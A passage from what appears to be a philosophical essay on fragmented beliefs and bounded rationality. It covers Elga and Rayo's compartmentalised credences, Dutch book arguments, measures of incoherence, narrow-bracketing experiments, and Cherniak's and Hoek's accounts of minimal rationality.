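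If Lewis's beliefs are in compartments, the observer can find the consistency she needs inside each one. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby counts Davidson among the philosophers who have suggested dividing beliefs up, citing his essay *Paradoxes of Irrationality*. A doubt like Davidson's is most convincing when someone is considering the whole contradiction at once. Cherniak describes a man, Jones, who has proved at different stages of a long derivation that a = b and that b = c. If Jones later wonders whether a = c, we assume that he isn't thinking of both results. But if we remind him of both and he still can't see that a = c, we begin to suspect that he is insincere or hasn't understood the question.

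A mind can be only so divided. Cherniak points out that if a person's beliefs were in a great many small, isolated compartments, he would miss so many inferences that an observer would have no reason to say he had beliefs. If they were in a few large compartments that he used in different situations, he might seem to be two people sharing a body. Lewis is far from either extreme, because his two maps of Princeton differ in their compass directions but are otherwise almost the same.

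### Choosing with part of what one believes

Standard decision theory represents all of a person's beliefs with one credence function, which assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the person believes it. These numbers, called credences, must be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will happen. A rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

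Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, adapt expected utility theory to people whose beliefs are in compartments. They give a person a separate credence function for each choice condition, a type of situation where she has to choose, defined partly by what she has in mind at the time. Each function is coherent, but two functions can disagree. In each condition, she should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to that condition's function.

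*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of a crossword solver who has to find a six-letter word ending in "mt". She can spell "dreamt" and would readily use it in an essay, but she leaves the squares blank. She has the information, but not in a form she can use for this purpose. The paper compares this to searching a printed telephone directory for the owner of a particular number. An ordinary directory lists people by name, so the search could mean reading hundreds of pages. A directory that lists the same entries by number gives the answer at once.

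To apply the theory to the traveller, suppose catching her train is worth £60 to her and she thinks it must leave from platform 4 or platform 9. Her credences might be as follows.

| Choice condition | Credence in platform 4 | Credence in platform 9 | Expected value of going to 4 | Expected value of going to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is walking to her train and thinking of the departures board | 0.95 | 0.05 | £57.00 | £3.00 |
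| Someone asks which platform her train leaves from | 0.02 | 0.98 | £1.20 | £58.80 |

The table explains both her walk and her answer, which a single credence function could not do. If her credence in each platform were 0.5, for example, going to either would be worth £30, and she would have no reason to walk confidently to one or to name the other. With separate functions, however, someone who dealt with her in both conditions could sell her a pair of bets that would lose her money whichever platform the train used.

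The traveller's credences can differ like this only if the announcement changed the second row without changing the first. Egan points out that new evidence often reaches only some compartments. If it always reached all of them, they would grow more alike, and it would be a mystery how people came to have compartments. Similarly, a person who gives up a belief may keep conclusions she drew from it. The aircraft leader's outdated count remained in its subtask in much the same way.

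Platform 4 is the better choice of platform by the credences in the first row, but walking there may still be irrational under Elga and Rayo's rule, because they also count thinking as an action. This gives the traveller a third option, which is to stop and go over what she has heard since she looked at the board. Suppose this would take time worth 50p to her, and that she is sure it would tell her the right platform. She would then catch her train wherever it left from, so stopping to think is worth £59.50. Walking straight to platform 4 is worth only £57, so she should stop, even by the credences she is acting on.

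If her credence in platform 4 were 0.995, walking straight there would be worth £59.70, and under Elga and Rayo's rule she should keep going. She would still be acting against her own knowledge, because by the credences she has when asked about the platform, going to platform 4 instead of platform 9 costs her £57.60. The rule is based on what is available to her as she walks, whereas the standard for acting against one's own knowledge also includes what she could work out in a step or two. An agent can therefore follow the rule and still act irrationally in the way the traveller does.

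### How thinking brings beliefs together

A rational person doesn't have to know every truth of logic, but she should recognise the obvious ones. If she understands the word "and", she should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that if a single credence function meets this standard, it must also respect logical truths that are far from obvious. Suppose that A obviously entails B and that B obviously entails C. Her credence in B must then be at least as high as in A, and her credence in C at least as high as in B, so her credence in C must be at least as high as in A. A long proof consists of obvious steps like these, so she would have to be at least as confident of a difficult theorem as of the axioms behind it.

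They avoid this by requiring only local coherence. In each choice condition, a person's credences must follow a few rules for the sentences she is attending to. If these are A and B, the main rules are:

- Her credence in "not A" is 1 minus her credence in A.
- Her credence in "A or B" is her credence in A plus her credence in B, minus her credence in "A and B".
- Her credence in "A and B" is no higher than her credence in A or her credence in B.

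Even local coherence can be too strict a requirement. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with an example about a poker player waiting for a card from a full deck. She knows that the chance of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52, and of the ace of hearts 1/52. To be locally coherent, she must have a credence of exactly 16/52 that the card will be an ace or a heart, even before doing the sum. Elga and Rayo accept that a more realistic version of the requirement would have to match what the person finds obvious.

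As a person thinks, she attends to new sentences and learns how they are connected. In Elga and Rayo's example, Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty arranges for Watson to be able to buy a bet for £5. It pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. If S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

Watson does not see at first that this is a contradiction. He could find out by taking it a piece at a time:

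1. "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is true.
2. "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is true.
3. The whole sentence therefore requires S and W to be true, but it also contains "not (W and S)", so it cannot be true.

In the model, each step makes a new piece of logical information available in all of Watson's compartments. By the end, his credence in the sentence is 0 in every compartment, and he declines the bet.

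He can also use expected utility to decide whether to start examining the sentence. Suppose his credence in it is 0.2 at first. Buying the bet at once is worth 0.2 × £100 − £5, or £15. If he expects that £1 worth of effort would show him whether the sentence is true, then thinking first and buying the bet only if it is true is worth 0.2 × £95 − £1, or £18, so he should think first. He can choose each further step in the same way, by asking whether he would gain more from examining a new part of the sentence or from rereading an old one. Elga and Rayo admit that weighing these options itself takes thought, and that an agent must at some point choose without weighing them.

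Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that this theory still credits people with far too much logical insight. Elga and Rayo represent the information in a compartment by a set of possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. Suppose one compartment of a logic student's beliefs contains a few premises and the rule that whenever "A" and "if A then B" are true, "B" is true. Every conclusion she could reach from her premises by this rule is then true in all the worlds in that set. According to the theory, she would immediately know all of them, including those that would take an expert hours to derive.

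Elga and Rayo could reply that no compartment contains the general rule, only facts about how words like "and" apply to the sentences the person is attending to. Bjerring and Tang think this would be ad hoc, since first-year students learn and use such rules. They also doubt that limits on attention can solve the problem. Someone attending to P, Q and "P and Q" already has in mind every part of "Q and (P and Q)", so it is hard to see why the longer sentence should be out of her reach.

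This is a good objection to using compartments to explain every failure of logical insight. The chess player who misses a winning move may have the rules and the whole position in mind, so Jago's limit on the number of inferences explains her mistake better. But the traveller and Smith each needed only one or two inferences, which they missed because they did not have the right beliefs in mind together. The objection does not count against that explanation.

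### Whether compartments explain anything

Norby makes a more general objection, using a version of Lewis's example in which a man called Magellan has inconsistent beliefs about two streets. Suppose we say that Magellan acts on a belief whenever the compartment that contains it is active. We then need to know what "active" means. If it means only that the beliefs in the compartment are guiding what he does, we have said only that he acts on a belief whenever he acts on it.

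We can predict which belief Magellan will use only if we know what affects recall, such as how recently he used the belief and whether something around him brings it to mind. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". Norby argues that psychologists can study these influences without mentioning compartments. He also doubts that compartments match any real division in memory, since a cue can bring back one fact about animals but not another, even if the brain stores both in the same system.

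Egan accepts that a theorist who can add a new compartment whenever someone does something unexpected can fit any behaviour and so explains none of it. He says theorists could prevent this by requiring compartments to correspond to how the mind actually stores information, or by limiting how freely an observer may ascribe them. He leaves the choice open but calls the question urgent.

Elga and Rayo take the second approach, because they want a theory that could apply to creatures with very different minds. They say that choice conditions should be fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, and coarse enough to describe it systematically. This aim is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the theorist's judgement.

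By that standard, some compartments explain more than others. Lewis's map of Princeton from Nassau Street predicts where he will point if asked for north, which way he will send his friend, and where he will look for the sunset. If the direction he pointed for north didn't fit with where he looked for the sunset, the map would be wrong. The two rows in the traveller's table explain much less, because their numbers were chosen to fit one walk and one answer. They would explain more if they also predicted that she would text her sister that she was on her way to platform 4.

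Cherniak's account can also be tested, because it is about memory. If he is right about Smith, someone who has just lit a bonfire should be less likely to take a match to a petrol tank, since the danger of fire will be fresh in his mind. Norby could fairly say that this prediction comes from the psychology of recall and that "compartment" is only a convenient name for the pattern. Even so, the name indicates which beliefs a person is likely to use together, which a list of his beliefs does not.

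Norby also argues that compartments blur the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may go along with your description although I know the tooth isn't gold. I then act in some situations as if it were gold, which is all the theory requires of a belief in a compartment. But we can use a reminder to tell the two apart, as we could with the 40 minutes that the traveller allowed for her taxi. If someone points out that the tooth isn't gold, I can say I knew that and keep using the description.

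### When people say one thing and do another

Sometimes one compartment guides what a person says and another guides what she does. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes Ben, who learns that roadworks will close the bridge on his way to work. He thinks to himself that he will have to go the long way round, and would say so to anyone who asked. But in the morning he leaves at his usual time and drives towards the bridge.

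Some philosophers hold that a person believes what he sincerely says and consciously judges, a view Marley-Payne calls intellectualism. On this view, Ben believes the bridge is closed, and something other than belief leads him to drive there. Tamar Gendler defends a similar position with the example of a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, who trembles while saying she is perfectly safe. Gendler argues that beliefs change as soon as the evidence does. If the visitor learned the glass was weak, she would immediately stop saying she was safe, but no assurance from the staff stops her trembling.

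Marley-Payne replies that speech does not always follow the evidence more closely than action. A baseball fielder who watches a ball in flight can run to where it will land, but can't say where that is. Conscious reasoning can even make people's judgements worse. In an experiment he cites, by Halberstadt and Levine (1999), basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting the result of a game were less accurate than those who did not. He concludes that we should attribute beliefs to people according to what they do rather than what they say.

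Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief treats speech as one of several dispositions that normally go with a belief. Elga and Rayo quote his example of a person who believes that there is beer in the fridge. Normally, she will say so if it comes up, look in the fridge when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, and be surprised if there is none. Someone who does only some of these things fits the description only partly, and Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between" beliefs. Elga and Rayo similarly ascribe a set of beliefs to a person when it predicts roughly what she is disposed to do across all her compartments.

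Whether Ben is irrational need not depend on which account is right. On either account, he has taken in the news about the roadworks and can use it to answer questions, but he doesn't use it to choose his route. If belief goes with speech, he drives towards a bridge that he believes is closed. If it goes with action, he believes that the bridge is open when he sets off, and his route makes sense given that belief. Reminding him of the news as he drives can show what kind of lapse his is.

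If Ben groans and turns round, he is like the traveller. A friend of Egan's made the same kind of mistake. When a power cut turned off the television, the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity, and might well have slapped their forehead when it did not start.

The visitor on the glass walkway, by contrast, already has in mind that the glass will hold her, and she trembles anyway. More memory or time to think would not stop her trembling, so limited resources do not cause it.

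Prejudice can be harder to classify. Marley-Payne describes white Americans who sincerely say that black people deserve equal treatment, but who are less likely to hire black candidates than white candidates with equally good CVs. Suppose a manager has favoured a white candidate in this way, and a colleague shows him the two equivalent CVs side by side. He may see at once that he has treated the candidates unequally and correct this, as the traveller corrects her mistake about the platform. If he instead looks for a new reason to prefer the white candidate, his belief in equality guides little besides what he says.

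## How inconsistent beliefs lead to losing choices

An agent whose credences vary by compartment can lose money whatever happens. Suppose Nora is thinking of Saturday's forecast, which mentions showers, and her credence that it will rain that day is 0.6. She buys a ticket from a bookmaker for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. An hour later she is thinking of how dry the month has been, and her credence in rain is 0.45. The bookmaker offers her 45 cents for the ticket, and she sells it, so she has lost 15 cents whether or not it rains.

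| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket for 60 cents | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Selling the ticket for 45 cents | −55 cents | +45 cents |
| Both trades together | −15 cents | −15 cents |

Nora learned nothing about the weather between the two trades. If she had heard a better forecast, selling would have been a sensible way to cut her losses. But her price depends only on what she is thinking about, so she will pay 60 cents again when she goes back to planning the picnic. The bookmaker could repeat the deal ten times and make $1.50 without knowing anything about Saturday's weather.

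An agent with flatly contradictory beliefs could lose even more. If Nora were certain of rain while planning and certain of dry weather while gardening, she would be willing to pay a full dollar for the ticket and then give it away.

### The argument from betting

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti later developed it. They used it to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, the usual version has three premises:

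1. An agent's credences fix the prices it considers fair. If its credence in rain is 0.6, it is willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents.
2. If its credences break the laws of probability, someone can combine bets at those prices so that the agent loses whatever happens.
3. It is irrational to be open to a guaranteed loss.

The first premise comes from expected utility theory, assuming the agent cares only about money and values every cent equally. At a price of 60 cents, Nora has a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing 60 cents. Her expected gain and expected loss are both 24 cents, so they cancel out.

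The second premise is a theorem, and it is easy to see why it holds for each of the basic laws:

- Credences must lie between 0 and 1. An agent with a credence of 1.1 would pay $1.10 for a ticket that can never pay more than $1.
- A logical truth must have a credence of 1. An agent whose credence in "it will rain or it won't" is 0.9 would sell a ticket for 90 cents that is bound to cost it $1.
- If two things can't both happen, the credence that one of them will happen must be the sum of their separate credences. Suppose an agent's credence is 0.3 that Ada will win a chess tournament, 0.2 that Ben will, and 0.6 that one of them will. A bookmaker sells it the "Ada or Ben" ticket for 60 cents and buys the two separate tickets from it for 50 cents in total. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel out and the agent has lost 10 cents. If its credence in "Ada or Ben" were 0.4, the bookmaker would reverse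 the trades.

Nora's credences may be coherent within each compartment, but together they are incoherent because the laws allow only one credence for each statement. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency, in which an agent evaluates the same option in conflicting ways. Ramsey described something similar when he wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

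The argument also works only if coherent agents can avoid a guaranteed loss. If a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from them too, avoiding a Dutch book would be no reason to be coherent. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that, roughly, no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

### Measuring incoherence

If Nora's ticket paid $100 instead of $1, she would lose $15 instead of 15 cents, but her credences would be no more incoherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets and look for the set of bets that maximizes this ratio. They consider three ways to measure the size of a bet and two ways to combine the sizes of several bets, either adding them or using only the largest. Nora's incoherence on each of the six resulting measures is as follows.

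| Size of each bet | Sizes added | Largest size only |
|---|---|---|
| What the ticket pays ($1 and $1) | 7.5% | 15% |
| The most Nora could lose (60 and 55 cents) | 13% | 25% |
| The most the bookmaker could lose (40 and 45 cents) | 18% | 33% |

No single figure is the correct one, but each measure can be used to compare agents. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together pay $1. It loses 20 cents on stakes of $2, or 10 per cent, so it is more incoherent than Nora, whose figure on the same measure is 7.5 per cent.

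Schervish and colleagues also apply their measures to the common statistical practice of testing every hypothesis at the 5 per cent significance level, however precise the data. In their example, a statistician does this with two sources of data, one twice as noisy as the other. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the statistician acts as if the hypothesis had a probability of about 0.76 in one case and 0.67 in the other. The statistician's incoherence is at most 8.3 per cent, on the same measure that gives 13 per cent for Nora.

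Measures like these matter to limited agents, who may never be fully coherent. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks why being less incoherent is better if one will fall short anyway. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, explains her answer with the example of Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on each side from him for 40 cents in total and collect a dollar however the coin lands. The table shows what happens as Joshua raises both credences together. Inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between his credences and the truth, which is 1 for the side that lands up and 0 for the other.

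| Credence in heads and in tails | Guaranteed loss as a share of the stakes | Inaccuracy, whichever side lands up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 |

Each step reduces the amount Joshua could be sure to lose and makes him more accurate, so he benefits even if he stops at 0.3. Staffel argues that incoherent agents can always find a path like this. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend the betting argument to incoherent agents who learn something new. They recommend that these agents avoid updating in ways that would increase the amount they could be sure to lose.

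Konek objects that a smaller guaranteed loss does not always mean better choices. Suppose Joshua knows that a coin lands heads only 20 per cent of the time. He can choose a safe option, worth 3 points on heads and 4 on tails, or a risky one, which loses 1 point on heads and gains 6 on tails. At the true chances, the risky option is worth 4.6 points on average and the safe one 3.8. If he decides by his credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses the risky option. But if he raises that credence towards 0.5 to become coherent, he switches to the safe option once it passes one third. He should instead keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8, which would also make him coherent.

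This does not undermine Staffel's answer for agents who have no other information, and Konek notes that she does not offer it as general advice about how to change one's credences. An agent with more information should use that information to decide which way to change them. Nora could stop losing money to the bookmaker by pricing the ticket at 99 cents on both occasions, but that price would be too high in a dry month.

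### Choices that lose only in combination

An agent can also make a losing combination of choices when its credences are coherent and all its beliefs are true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1981 with a pair of gambles. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with these amounts:

- **Decision 1:** A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25 per cent chance of gaining £10.
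- **Decision 2:** C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75 per cent chance of losing £10.

Participants were told to look at both decisions before choosing, and that the gains and losses would be added together. Many people take the safe gain in the first decision and gamble in the second, hoping to lose nothing. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that 60 per cent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose A and D when playing for small amounts of real money, and 73 per cent did when the amounts were large but imaginary.

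B is the same gamble as D with £10 added to every outcome. Someone who chooses B and C therefore has gamble D plus £2.50, which is the extra £10 minus the sure loss of £7.50. Someone who chooses A and D has gamble D plus £2.40. The risk is the same, but A and D pays 10p less. Economists call A and D a dominated combination, because anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer B and C. Unlike Nora, someone who chooses A and D may still come out ahead.

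Rabin and Weizsäcker recruited 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. A day in advance, they promised everyone £22 for attending, so that people would think of the money as their own and feel any losses from it. In one group, 53 people made the two decisions separately for real money. In another, 45 people made a single choice among the four combinations, with the payoffs already added up.

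| Combination | Possible results | Chosen as two decisions | Chosen as one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Certain loss of £5.10 | 21% | 11% |
| A and D | 25% chance of gaining £2.40, 75% chance of losing £7.60 | 28% | 0% |
| B and C | 25% chance of gaining £2.50, 75% chance of losing £7.50 | 11% | 38% |
| B and D | 6.25% chance of gaining £10, 37.5% chance of no change, 56.25% chance of losing £10 | 40% | 51% |

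A third group of 44 people made the two decisions with the same amounts but no real money at stake, and 34 per cent chose A and D. This was not significantly different from the 28 per cent who did so for real money. When Rabin and Weizsäcker multiplied the imaginary amounts by 100 for a fourth group of 48, 54 per cent chose A and D.

They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using large imaginary dollar amounts. In this version of the same problem, 66 per cent chose the dominated combination when they saw two separate decisions, and 6 per cent did when they saw one combined decision. Combining the decisions helped less with a new pair of gambles that Rabin and Weizsäcker had designed. About half chose the dominated combination when they saw the decisions separately, and 29 per cent still chose it when the sums were done for them. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation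 for this.

They call the habit of evaluating each decision separately "narrow bracketing", and estimate that people made about 89 per cent of the decisions in the survey this way. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is unlikely. The drop from 28 per cent to zero in the laboratory is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

Participants could choose A and D without holding a false belief. They could accept the correct odds and amounts given in the instructions and still make these choices by considering them one at a time. It is less clear how easily they could have avoided this mistake, because the combined version also did the arithmetic for them. Comparing all four combinations takes several calculations, so some participants may have been more like the chess player who misses a winning move than like the traveller.

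Tversky and Kahneman's example depends on people being cautious about gains and willing to gamble on losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the problem is much more general. Suppose a person would give up 50p on average to avoid a certain gamble, but only 20p if every outcome were £100 higher. Someone can then construct a pair of choices that, if she makes them separately, leave her almost 30p worse off than she could have been for the same risk. The only people immune to this are those whose caution about a gamble never changes when the same amount is added to every outcome. Rabin and Weizsäcker don't claim to know how often such pairs occur in everyday life, but they point out that one pair is enough to make a person's whole set of choices dominated.

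### How much of the betting argument survives

Nora loses money only if someone offers her both trades, which may never happen. She could even profit. If she bought the ticket for 45 cents while gardening and sold it for 60 cents while planning the picnic, she would gain 15 cents whatever the weather. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses this possibility in his "Czech Book" argument, a parody in which people ought to be incoherent because incoherence could guarantee them a profit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also shows how to repair the original argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.

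Incoherence therefore does not guarantee that an agent will lose money. But an agent that has to trade at its own prices with an opponent who wants its money should make those prices coherent. An agent can also lose money without an opponent. Nora might pay a deposit on a marquee while she is thinking of the forecast, then cancel the marquee while she is thinking of the dry month, and lose the deposit.

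Another objection is that an agent may accept two bets separately but refuse them as a package. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would happily take either of two bets that risk $2 for a chance to win enough to buy a magazine, but he won't take both, because he might lose all $4 and have to walk home. His refusal is reasonable, so defenders of the betting argument can't assume that bets an agent accepts one at a time are also acceptable together. They can replace money with utility, but then they have to assume that the utility of the package is the sum of the utilities of the separate bets.

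An incoherent agent can protect itself by considering its bets together. The man with the bus fare avoids trouble because he remembers the first bet when someone offers him the second. Nora would also refuse if the bookmaker asked her to buy a ticket for 60 cents and sell it back for 45 cents. None of the 45 people who saw the London gambles as a package chose A and D. The objection applies much less to an agent that evaluates each bet alone, as limited agents often do.

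Some philosophers reply to both objections that a Dutch book matters only as a symptom of a fault in the agent's credences, not because the agent loses money. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, compares being more confident of P than of "P or Q" to believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, defines incoherence by analogy with logical inconsistency. On her definition, an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved.

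The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credences alone do not make any bet fair. An agent also has to value the outcomes in a particular way, so the fault lies in its credences and values together. Even so, an incoherent agent that evaluates bets by their expected value will consider each of several bets fair although together they guarantee a loss. This is a fault in how it evaluates its options, whether or not anyone profits from it. The bookmaker needs to know only Nora's prices, so her loss does not depend on the bookmaker being better informed about the outcomes.

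Even so, a guaranteed loss isn't always a sign of poor reasoning. Someone who has no idea whether a difficult mathematical statement is true may reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in it. She would then consider 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the statement is a logical truth, selling the ticket at that price guarantees her a loss of 50 cents. It would be harsh to call her irrational for not having found a proof, though whether a limited agent should try to remove this kind of incoherence is a separate question.

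Nora's fault is easier to correct, because she already has both pieces of evidence and only needs to consider them together. The fault lies in the combination of her two prices, not in either one by itself, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip say of structural irrationality in general. If the forecast and the dry month together support a credence of 0.52, she paid 8 cents too much for the ticket and then sold it for 7 cents too little. If they support 0.58, she paid 2 cents too much and sold it for 13 cents too little. The total is always 15 cents, so at least one of her trades must have gone against her evidence as a whole, although she can't tell which from the loss alone.

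## How much consistency a limited agent owes

Nora probably has many inconsistencies besides her two prices for the ticket. No bookmaker will ever find most of them, and it is unclear whether she should look for them herself. On a traditional view in logic and decision theory, a rational agent's beliefs are all consistent and deductively closed, meaning that the agent believes everything that follows from them.

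Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, points out how unlike us such an agent would be. It would know how to solve a Rubik's cube as soon as it saw the scrambled faces, and it would never need a calculator.

### Whether an agent can owe what it cannot do

If a truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is not strong enough to lift it, most people would say that she has no duty to lift it, though she should phone for help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain the principle that "ought" implies "can". Applied to beliefs, the principle gives a short argument against the ideal:

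1. An agent ought to do something only if it can.
2. No finite agent can check all its beliefs for consistency.
3. So no finite agent ought to check all its beliefs for consistency.

The size of the truth tables at the start supports the claim about finite agents. But the argument's conclusion is about checking for consistency, whereas the ideal requires only that an agent's beliefs be consistent. An agent that believed very little could meet the ideal without checking. Cherniak allows for this by saying that, among agents that are not extremely cautious about forming beliefs, only those that found much of mathematics trivial could meet the ideal.

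The argument works better against deductive closure, because an agent can't achieve closure by holding fewer beliefs. Even one belief has infinitely many consequences, and Cherniak notes that most of them are too complex for anyone to state in a lifetime.

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee deny that "ought" implies "can" for beliefs. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of one of their examples, the evidence shows that Belinda's son is guilty of a crime, but she finds the evidence so disturbing that she cannot assess it properly. It still seems that she ought to believe he is guilty. They also mention teachers whose standard for an A is out of reach for most students, but that example is weaker because some students do get an A.

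Belinda's case shows that we can judge a belief by a standard the believer cannot meet, but not that Belinda has failed in a duty. We can say that her evidence supports his guilt without blaming her for being unable to accept it, just as we can say that Abe needs someone to lift the truck without blaming Beth.

Defenders of the ideal can accept this and say that it serves to measure how far an agent falls short. Physics teachers begin with frictionless objects, although none exist, and we might similarly judge real thinkers by how close they come to perfect consistency. A reflective adult, for example, checks more of her beliefs than a small child does and seems more rational for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that physicists later add friction to get a more accurate model, whereas many philosophers treat the ideal agent as the final standard.

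Aiming for perfect consistency also has a practical problem. The traveller could get closer to it by spending the morning checking her beliefs about Yorkshire, or by refusing to form beliefs about anything uncertain, including trains, but either way she would miss the 10.40. Cherniak argues that it would be irrational for a limited agent even to try to meet the ideal, because the agent nearly always has something better to do. So we can use the ideal to measure how far an agent falls short, as the measures of incoherence do for Nora's credences, but not to decide how much of that shortfall the agent should make up.

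### Some inferences, but not all

Cherniak asks how rational a creature has to be to have beliefs at all. His answer, minimal rationality, has two main parts. The creature must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem useful to it. It must also remove some, but not necessarily all, of any inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs.

He argues for this by ruling out the alternatives. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and watches the opponent run to save the photograph. Holmes relies on his opponent wanting to keep the photograph and believing that smoke means fire and that fire destroys photographs.

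| If having beliefs required | What Holmes could have predicted |
|---|---|
| No rationality | Nothing. His opponent might believe all this and never conclude that the photograph was in danger, or might also believe that smoke is harmless and act on that |
| Perfect rationality | Nothing. His opponent is sometimes forgetful, so would not count as having beliefs |
| Some rationality | His opponent will probably run to the photograph |

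Requiring believers to be perfectly rational would exclude everyone else too. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. If believing something required seeing all its useful consequences, none of these mathematicians would believe the axioms.

Cherniak adds that the creature must avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given its beliefs. Otherwise, something that behaved at random would qualify as having any set of beliefs an observer chose, since it would eventually do something that fit them.

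This minimum is only what it takes to have beliefs, and an agent can owe more. Cherniak describes a higher standard, pragmatic rationality, under which an agent ought to make every inference that is sound, feasible for it, and apparently useful given what it believes and wants.

| Inference | Sound? | Feasible? | Apparently useful? | Does the agent owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller infers that her train leaves from platform 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
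| She infers that her train leaves from platform 9 or Princeton is in France | yes | yes | no | no |
| A chess player works out a win that would take her days to find | yes | no | yes | no |

The traveller easily passes the minimum, because she found the station and paid for her coffee, but she falls short of the higher standard at the one point where it matters. Cherniak sets out this standard for inferences, but it extends naturally to contradictions. An agent would have to remove the contradictions that it can feasibly find and that affect what it is trying to do. Nora's two prices for the same ticket are such a contradiction, at least while she is dealing with a bookmaker.

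### Whether "some" is too vague

The philosopher Anthony Appiah doubted that Cherniak's conditions were strict enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that an agent who removed a few inconsistent beliefs, but only on Tuesdays, would still meet the minimum. Dennett had already asked how anyone could choose a standard below perfection without choosing arbitrarily.

Cherniak accepts some vagueness and thinks it can be useful. If a guest is about to sit on an antique chair, you can warn her that it is fragile without first finding out how much weight it will bear. He also expects psychology to make "some" more precise, partly through a theory of which inferences people find easy. Most people find it easier to infer "if the game is on, it isn't raining" from "if it rains, the game is off" than to prove a theorem about "every" and "some". The other part is his theory of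 memory, which explained Smith's mistake with the match.

These theories help with prediction. An observer who knows that a person can spot a certain kind of contradiction on Tuesday has good reason to expect that he can still do so on Wednesday. They also help with judgement, because someone who needed to remove his contradictions and could have, but didn't, would fall short of pragmatic rationality even if he met the minimum.

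The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder case, in which an inference is obvious to Alice but not to a typical person. Cherniak's higher standard depends on what is feasible for the particular agent, so Alice has to make the inference, but her neighbour may not have to. That seems fair, but an observer then has to know Alice quite well before judging her. Feasibility is also still a matter of degree. An inference that takes Alice ten minutes might be feasible on a quiet afternoon but not on a station platform.

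### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek thinks he can say exactly how much consistency a limited agent owes. He builds on the idea, which he credits to Seth Yalcin and others, that every belief is an answer to a question. On this view, a question sorts all the ways the world could be into groups, one for each complete answer, and a belief rules out some of the groups. One question is part of another if any complete answer to the larger question also answers the smaller one. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?"

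Hoek proposes two rules for a minimally rational agent. Its beliefs about a question must match its beliefs about every part of that question, and it must not believe an outright absurdity. Someone who believes that it is 13 March therefore also believes that it is March, without having to work it out. The rules also forbid some contradictions, which Hoek calls blatant. For example, an agent that follows the rules cannot believe both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18, because each belief answers a question that includes "How old is Jill?" and the answers conflict. Hoek allows a minimally rational agent to have other contradictions, which he calls opaque.

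His example of an opaque contradiction is Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that the party is on Wednesday, but hasn't connected the two facts. Joe looks in his diary, sees nothing for Wednesday evening, and concludes that he is free.

| Joe's belief | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| I have Wednesday free | What do I have to do on Wednesday? |
| I have to go to Sarah's party | Do I have to go to Sarah's party? |
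| The party is on Wednesday | When is the party? |

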